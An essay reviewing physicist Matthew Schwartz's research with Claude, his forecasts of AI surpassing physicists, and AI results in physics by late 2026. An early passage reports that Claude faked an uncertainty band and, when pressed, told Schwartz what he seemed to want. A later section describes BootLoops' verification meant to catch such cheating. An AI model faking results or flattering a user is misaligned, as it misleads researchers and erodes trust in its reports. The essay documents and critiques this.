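At least one error survived in the January 7 version of *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026). The paper gives the formula for C shown above with 3/2 in place of 3, so the Mercedes arrangement would have a C of 3/8. The mistake does not affect the position of the shoulder, because the paper locates it with a separate, correct formula for three particles. Schwartz says Claude kept making this kind of error, a stray factor of 2, in its numerical work.

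People who argue that current models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their developers and users want, have quoted Schwartz's account of the faked results. The account is good evidence of Claude's behaviour, since he asked for an honest uncertainty band and got a cosmetic one, but much weaker evidence of its motive. Schwartz's statement that Claude was "hoping I wouldn't notice" is his interpretation. Claude admitted to cheating when he confronted it, but he also found that under pressure it would give whatever answer he seemed to want, so its confessions are not very informative either.

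### Was it ten times faster?

Schwartz concludes that Claude made his research ten times faster. The project took two weeks with Claude, and he estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student. His estimate for working alone implies a speedup of about 6.5 to 11 times, so tenfold is near the top of that range. His estimate for working with a student implies a speedup of at least 26 times, but professors take on students partly to train them.

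These are estimates of work that nobody did, and they cover a single calculation whose method he had helped to invent. His output since then doesn't suggest a general tenfold gain. By March 2026 he was using LLMs for all his research and had four or five projects running at once, and people were asking why he wasn't publishing a paper every two weeks. He answered that he saw no reason to, and that he was trying ambitious problems and most of those attempts fail.

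The experiment is also weak evidence of what a less expert user could do. Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and he still needed hours to identify the wrong formula. Someone who didn't know the subject would probably have published it. The physics result is modest. According to the paper, the C-parameter's shoulder lies where data are relatively sparse, whereas the shoulder of a related quantity called heavy jet mass affects measurements of the strength of the strong force. Schwartz thinks this may be his most important paper, but because of the method rather than the physics.

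The essay was one of two pieces that Anthropic published to launch its science blog, so the company had an interest in a good story. Schwartz later worked for Anthropic as a contractor on another project, as Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) disclose in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. The disclosure does not cover the C-parameter work. But the essay is unusually frank about faked results for a piece on a company's website, which makes it easier to believe.

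Physicists noticed Schwartz's work. He says he received a flood of emails and invitations, and that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held an emergency meeting about LLMs soon after he visited. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, wanted to see a model make progress on something he knew from experience to be hard, so he publicly challenged AI companies with a problem from his old field. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) reports that Claude met the challenge within about a month by computing a scattering amplitude to nine loops (a very high order of approximation) in a simplified relative of QCD. His account also appeared on Anthropic's blog, but unlike Schwartz, he did not run the model himself on the problem he chose.

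Claude has changed a good deal since Opus 4.5, which made the errors in the C-parameter project and was a year old by the end of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems related to quantum gravity by November.

### Claude-shaped problems

In the summer of 2026, Schwartz stopped trying to make Claude work like a physicist. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a search for problems that suit what current LLMs do well. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (2026) explains that often one field is stuck on such a problem but another solved it long ago. Few people know both fields, but an LLM has some knowledge of nearly every field and can write the code to apply one field's methods in another.

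To make this practical, he and Claude built BootLoops, a toolkit he released in October 2026. It is a harness, the software through which someone operates a model. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a strict division of work in which Claude plans a calculation, runs the programs it needs and reads their output, while the programs produce every number. If no suitable program exists, Claude writes one, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the collection. The programs are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

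Much of the toolkit is for computing Feynman integrals, and its central trick is to find a formula without deriving it. A small example uses the dilogarithm at $x = 1$:

$$I = -\int_0^1 \frac{\ln(1-t)}{t}\,dt = 1.644934\ldots$$

A program can compute this number to as many digits as anyone wants. A second program then looks for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, not all zero, that satisfy

$$a\,I + b\,\pi^2 + c = 0$$

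It finds $a = 6$, $b = -1$ and $c = 0$, so $I = \pi^2/6$. The fraction 227/138 fits just as well to five decimal places, and only the sixth rules it out. BootLoops therefore accepts a match only if its whole numbers are far smaller than a chance match to that many digits would require.

A real Feynman integral is a function of masses and momenta, so one constant is not enough. The programs first find where the function can become singular, which limits the kinds of logarithms and more complicated functions it can contain. They then list every allowed combination, with unknown coefficients. Symmetries and other constraints reduce the number of unknown coefficients to between a hundred and a thousand, and high-precision values of the integral at selected points fix the rest.

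The result must then agree with a separate numerical calculation to at least 30 digits, at points not used to find it. This agreement is not a proof, but the odds of a coincidence are about one in $10^{30}$. According to DeepTech, the BootLoops website says this standard is meant to prevent AI from cheating. A model that smooths a curve to please its user would fail this test. Claude wrote or modified many of the programs, including the one that usually supplies the comparison values, so BootLoops also includes two unmodified public programs that share no code with the others.

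Schwartz reports formulas for 30 integrals. Fifteen agree with results other physicists had already published, and he could find no earlier calculation of the other 15. Many of the 30 involve elliptic functions or still more complicated ones, which go beyond the polylogarithms of his 2022 work. DeepTech reports that Claude kept returning to the simplest functions until Schwartz pushed it towards the elliptic ones.

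### From particle physics to other fields

The same integrals turn up in statistics. Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact sequence is $1/2^{10}$, or 1/1024. If its bias $x$ is unknown and every value is equally likely beforehand, the probability is

$$\int_0^1 x^8 (1-x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{495}$$

The data are therefore about twice as probable under the second hypothesis, which is weak evidence of bias. The integrand, like that of a Feynman integral, consists of polynomials raised to powers. For a coin, the powers are the numbers of heads and tails. Biologists use larger integrals of this type to compare family trees of species, and they usually estimate the integrals by random sampling. Programs written for collider physics can compute many of these integrals exactly.

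DeepTech reports that Schwartz and 19 collaborators started with about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. Anthropic's summary of Schwartz's essay is less specific about the fields, mentioning ecology, population genetics and "a dozen other fields".

Economics journals often require authors to publish their data and code. For the economics project, Schwartz and colleagues had an LLM rerun the calculations for 4,452 articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. One mismatched number is enough for a flag, so a flagged article's conclusions may still be correct. In 496 articles, the LLM made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy.

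According to DeepTech, Schwartz could tell at once whether a breakthrough Claude claimed in physics was real, and often it was nonsense. He could not judge results in other fields himself, so he took them to specialists, who kept telling him that the mathematics was right but the conclusion was uninteresting.

One study was of the forest on Barro Colorado Island, in the Panama Canal, where ecologists have monitored the trees more thoroughly than in any other tropical forest. In 2001 Stephen Hubbell proposed neutral theory, the idea that species in such a forest might rise and fall entirely by chance. Rampal Etienne derived an equation in 2005 that made an exact test possible in principle, but nobody managed to solve it for a large set of real data until Claude did, twenty years later. DeepTech reports that the mix of tree species was changing 4.5 times as fast as neutral theory allows.

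Schwartz showed the calculation to James O'Dwyer, an expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer admired it but said that most ecologists wouldn't care much, because they already knew that luck alone doesn't explain real forests. He suggested instead that they subtract what Claude calculated luck would produce and study the remainder, where competition and natural selection show up. Together they built a simple model of trees' life histories that matches the measurements closely, and they are trying to extend it to forests elsewhere. Schwartz joked that he had become a Claude operator who translated its output for O'Dwyer.

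Much the same happened in population genetics. Claude found an exact solution to a 1992 formula for how natural selection affects rare mutations, and applied it to DNA from about 730,000 people. The Harvard biologist Michael Desai thought the mathematics was sound but the question wasn't very valuable, and proposed studying pairs of neighbouring mutations instead. Claude analysed 5.7 billion pairs from 113 Gambian genomes and found that gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one, accounted for about 95% of the departures from the standard model of ancestry. Most classic statistical analyses of linked mutations had ignored gene conversion.

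Schwartz could not have used the 30-digit test to decide which of these questions was worth asking. O'Dwyer and Desai could judge that, but both then joined the projects he had asked them to assess, so their approval is not an outside review.

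## Why does he expect AI to outdo human physicists, and how soon?

Claude still needed O'Dwyer and Desai to tell it which questions mattered. Schwartz expects AI to stop needing this guidance because it is improving quickly while people are not.

In his 2022 essay, Schwartz compared the parameters of a language model with synapses, the connections between neurons. A honeybee has about 1 billion synapses, a cat 10 trillion and a person 100 trillion. Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters, while the leading models of a few years earlier had about 100 million. From this he estimated that models grow roughly tenfold each year. By comparison, our ancestors' brains took 10 million years to triple. He concluded that language models would reach the human level within a few years and surpass it by the end of the decade.

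At tenfold growth a year, the number of years models would need to get from PaLM to the human brain is

$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{100\times10^{12}}{540\times10^{9}}\right)\approx 2.3$$

Google announced PaLM in April 2022, so models should have drawn level in the summer of 2024. By 2026 they should have had about 5.4 quadrillion parameters, 54 times the brain's number of synapses. The largest open models, whose developers publish the figure, have at most a few trillion, about a thousand times fewer. The leading labs rarely disclose theirs. But at one byte per parameter, a single copy of a 5.4-quadrillion-parameter model would fill the memory of something like 20,000 advanced AI chips, so it's very unlikely that anyone is running one. Schwartz nevertheless told an audience in March 2026 that models were still growing about tenfold a year, according to Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*

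Parameter count is also a poor measure of intelligence. PaLM had about a nineteenth as many parameters as a cat has synapses, yet Minerva, which Google built from it, answered college-level science questions. Schwartz concedes in the essay that size isn't everything, and adds that training is becoming more efficient and that machines can generate their own training data, as the Go program AlphaGo did. Those are better reasons to expect progress than the comparison with brains.

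His argument holds up better if it is based on measured capability instead of size. *The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) reports that the engineering dean David Parkes said at a Harvard panel in April 2026 that AI capabilities were doubling every seven months. That is slightly more than threefold growth a year, while tenfold growth would require a doubling about every three and a half months. Progress may be even faster than Parkes said. In January, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that models would be able to complete half the time by the end of 2026. By early March her forecast already looked too low, she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026). Models are therefore improving very fast by this measure too, but it can't be used to predict when they will overtake physicists, because choosing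 a research problem is not like completing a software task of a given length.

### From first-year student to postdoc

For nearer dates, Schwartz instead measures AI progress by the stages of graduate school. At Harvard, first-year theory students (G1s) mostly take classes, and second-year students (G2s) do well-defined projects such as the C-parameter calculation. From the third year, students choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong. Schwartz wrote in March 2026 that LLMs had reached the G1 level around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the work for nearly any course Harvard offers. Based on the C-parameter calculation, he judged that they had reached G2 by December. "By blunt extrapolation", he expected them to reach PhD or postdoc level around March 2027.

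Schwartz doesn't show his arithmetic, but he probably assumes that models progress as much in four months as a student does in a year. Four more years of graduate school would then take sixteen months and end in April 2027. This extrapolation uses only two data points, and the second rests on one project. It also assumes that every year is an equally large step, though by his own description the third year requires a new kind of ability.

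His forecasts refer to several different milestones:

| When he said it | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Language models move beyond humans | By 2030 |
| March 2026, essay | AI reaches PhD or postdoc level | About March 2027 |
| March 2026, talk | LLMs surpass human intelligence | About 2031 |
| March 2026, essay | AI outperforms people in every domain | About 2036 |
| October 2026 | AI does most of the creative steps and writes whole papers by itself | Summer 2027 |
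| October 2026 | People can't understand what AI is doing | Summer 2028 |

The October remarks come from his interview with Kagan-Kans, as retold by the Chinese science site Guokr (2026). His forecasts for 2031 and 2036 are compatible, since a machine could be smarter than any physicist and still be unable to align a laser. The October forecasts are bolder than those from March. In March he could not explain well how models would get from G2 to a PhD, but by October he was certain that they would be writing papers unaided within a year.

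### Einsteins and cats

In March, Schwartz spoke at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in Denver, in a session meant to give young physicists career advice. He said that if physicists' talent follows a bell curve, AI could shift the whole curve upwards, and a century could have 10,000 Einsteins instead of one.

A shift can do this because a bell curve falls off steeply at its edge. Suppose a century produces a million physicists and one of them is an Einstein. To get 10,000, AI would have to raise everyone by about 2.4 standard deviations, which would make the median physicist better than 99% of today's. That would be a very large improvement for a tool to produce, and the calculation assumes that AI helps everyone equally and that a single scale can measure talent. It also leaves out whether physics has 10,000 discoveries as important as Einstein's left to make. And if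 machines do surpass people by 2031, as he said in the same talk, physicists raised to Einstein's level by AI would have little time to work before machines overtook them.

He thinks some of those discoveries may be beyond people altogether. He compares people with cats that will never understand chess, because machines can visualise higher-dimensional spaces, keep far more in memory and handle more complex equations. At the Harvard panel, the physicist Christopher Stubbs wondered whether an AI would one day say that it understood quantum gravity but that people weren't smart enough to follow the explanation. Pattison reports that Schwartz expected this "sooner rather than later". People's limited memory is a weak reason to expect it, though, because they already use paper and computers for calculations too large to do in their heads.

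### Taste or creativity?

Schwartz thinks models are held back by a lack of taste, the sense of which research directions might lead somewhere before anyone has followed them. He doesn't think they lack creativity. "LLMs are profoundly creative," he wrote in March. He believes physicists acquire taste through long experience, as carpenters and designers do, and that it has been undervalued because solving problems was hard and the credit went to whoever solved them. Once technical skill is widespread, he expects good work to be distinguished by its choice of problem.

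In 1983 Robert Laughlin relied on taste to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, which involves a vast number of strongly interacting electrons. No computer could have handled the direct calculation, so he guessed a formula with the right symmetry and limiting behaviour, and won a Nobel Prize for it. Sous (2026) uses this example in *Is Physics Dead?* to argue that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter. Sous also finds that AI agents on a research project still drift, forget earlier results and struggle to identify the next meaningful step.

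Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke in a personal capacity after Schwartz in Denver, disagreed with him about creativity. He said LLMs give the consensus answer to hard questions, while the best physicists give a different one. He called asking questions the essence of being a good physicist and said it was, "at least so far", entirely a human domain. The blog post *ai and practice of theoretical physics* (2026) calls Schwartz's claim about creativity "provocative" and reports that a colleague found the tools much less effective on underexplored problems in higher dimensions.

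If Schwartz is right, models already produce good ideas among many bad ones, and an expert only has to pick them out. His later work with Claude partly supports Ginsberg, because O'Dwyer and Desai, not Claude, came up with the better questions in the forest and genetics projects. But those are only two projects, and Claude had been looking for problems that suited its tools.

Schwartz and Ginsberg disagreed less about the future. Chua reports that all four speakers came to agree that people contribute taste, creativity or good questions, and that Schwartz and Ginsberg each predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. Ginsberg's defence of human physicists may therefore no longer hold by around 2036, the date in Schwartz's forecast.

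### What AI had done in physics by late 2026

Physicists have since tested AI on solving research problems that someone else has posed. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day. One asks for the Page time of a black string (a stretched-out relative of a black hole), which is roughly when the information that fell in starts to come back out. To solve it, an expert would find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program that solves them without failing at the endpoints. One of that paper's authors needed about a day.

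GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with no hints, for under $3 each on average. Without internet access, it and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the literature. The models improved quickly. Kagan-Kans reports that in May a leading model failed the first problem that Suvrat Raju, one of the project's coordinators, tried on it, and that in September the best models were solving about 60% of the set.

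On Schwartz's scale, this is G2 work done faster and more reliably than any student could. Chandra and colleagues say professors often give such adaptations to students who are starting research. To create a problem like these, someone must first build a theory, ask the right question about it and turn that question into a calculation. The test covers none of these steps.

Other tests had given much lower scores, but some were faulty. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six of the tests. One automatic grader marked $P/(3\sqrt6)$ wrong because its answer key had the equivalent $\sqrt6\,P/18$. On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 32%. It scored 83% on the 56 challenges the physicists examined, before any repairs, and 88% on the 54 they kept.

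In October, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *PHYRD* that five models were still weak at working out what follows when the theoretical conditions behind known results are changed. Without reference material, the models solved between 19% and 74% of these problems. Even with tools, they made conceptual errors and left gaps in their arguments.

The nine-loop amplitude is more impressive than any test score, because nobody already knew the answer. In August 2026, von Hippel named it in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026) as one of the results that would make him really start to worry. Lance Dixon of Stanford and his collaborators had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Claude Fable 5.1 computed the ninth in several days, according to China's *Science and Technology Daily* (2026). It used a method developed by Dixon and others, which starts with a large set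 of candidate functions and uses physical laws to eliminate the wrong ones. Claude did the calculation in two independent ways, which agreed on more than 100,000 coefficients and cost a few thousand dollars in total. Dixon verified the result.

Anthropic's physicists described the problem to Claude in one sentence and then asked only for progress reports. Eight months earlier, Schwartz had needed to supervise Claude constantly through a much easier calculation. The change is strong evidence for Schwartz's view of how fast AI is improving. It is weak evidence about taste, because von Hippel chose the problem, and he says he wanted one that was hard to compute rather than one that needed a new idea.

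In October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons without quarks, is mathematically sound in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory since 1954 without such a proof. A panel led by the Nobel laureate David Gross accepted the 1,147-page proof. Guokr reports that physicists were less excited than mathematicians might expect, because they had always assumed the result was true. Andreas Karch said it only settled a detail for people who are fussy about mathematics.

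By late November nobody had credited AI with a major discovery in physics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said some physicists he knows put physics only 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. Daniel Harlow of MIT sees a deeper difference between the two fields, because no computer can certify that someone has found the theory of quantum gravity, and it isn't clear what the rules are. Schwartz thinks this obstacle is temporary. Karch says physics is short of experiments, not ideas. To observe quantum effects of gravity directly, physicists would need a collider about $10^{15}$ times as powerful as the LHC, and with the LHC's technology its radius would be hundreds of light years. An AI with better taste would still lack that collider, though it might suggest a cheaper experiment.

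### What should students do?

Schwartz advises students in every field to take LLMs seriously and pay for a subscription. He warns them not to dismiss a model because it once made something up. He recommends experimental work to those who want a career in science, because no amount of computing can reveal what is inside a human cell. He also thinks robots are a long way from reaching into a cramped vacuum chamber and tightening a stubborn bolt by feel.

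His outlook for theorists is less encouraging. He can imagine that once AI outperforms people at everything, theoretical physics will become like music theory or French literature, a subject for people who enjoy thinking in a certain way. He finds it ironic that the humanities, which science and engineering have been displacing for 30 years, may be the only part of the university that survives.

If taste comes from long experience, as Schwartz thinks, a more immediate problem is how students will get that experience. He says himself that the grunt work he now gives to Claude is one of the main ways they learn. Karch told Kagan-Kans that physicists come to understand the concepts by doing enough routine problems, and he doesn't see how students could skip that step. Raju has stopped taking PhD students until he can tell what they will face. Michael Brenner, who teaches at Harvard and leads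 AI research for science at Google, is more optimistic. He told the *New York Times* that he wished he were a graduate student now. At the Harvard panel he predicted that students would no longer earn PhDs for dull projects that a machine could do faster, and would have to pursue questions that matter.

Schwartz made a similar prediction in March, that people would use their new speed to work on harder problems, "quality, not quantity". Quantity has risen first, with physicists posting about 30% more papers in high-energy theory from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to Guokr. The largest annual rise in the previous 20 years was 8%. Schwartz thinks many of these papers are badly written but the science in them is probably fairly solid.

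He has said little about the dangers of AI or how governments should regulate it. He told the Harvard panel that he had been going around saying "The sky is falling!", but he was talking about how AI is changing scientific work. The closest he comes to a rule is about responsibility. He wanted to list Claude as a co-author of the C-parameter paper, but accepted the objection that an LLM can't answer for its errors, and took full responsibility himself.

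Several physicists told Kagan-Kans whether they would accept the end of human physics in exchange for a theory of quantum gravity. Schwartz joked that this would be selling his soul to the devil, and said he would do it. Juan Maldacena, one of the most cited theorists alive, doesn't mind who creates knowledge as long as people can still understand it, but Schwartz expects people to lose that ability. Harlow would refuse. He said he probably wouldn't even read the answer, and would find a bar where he could play the piano.
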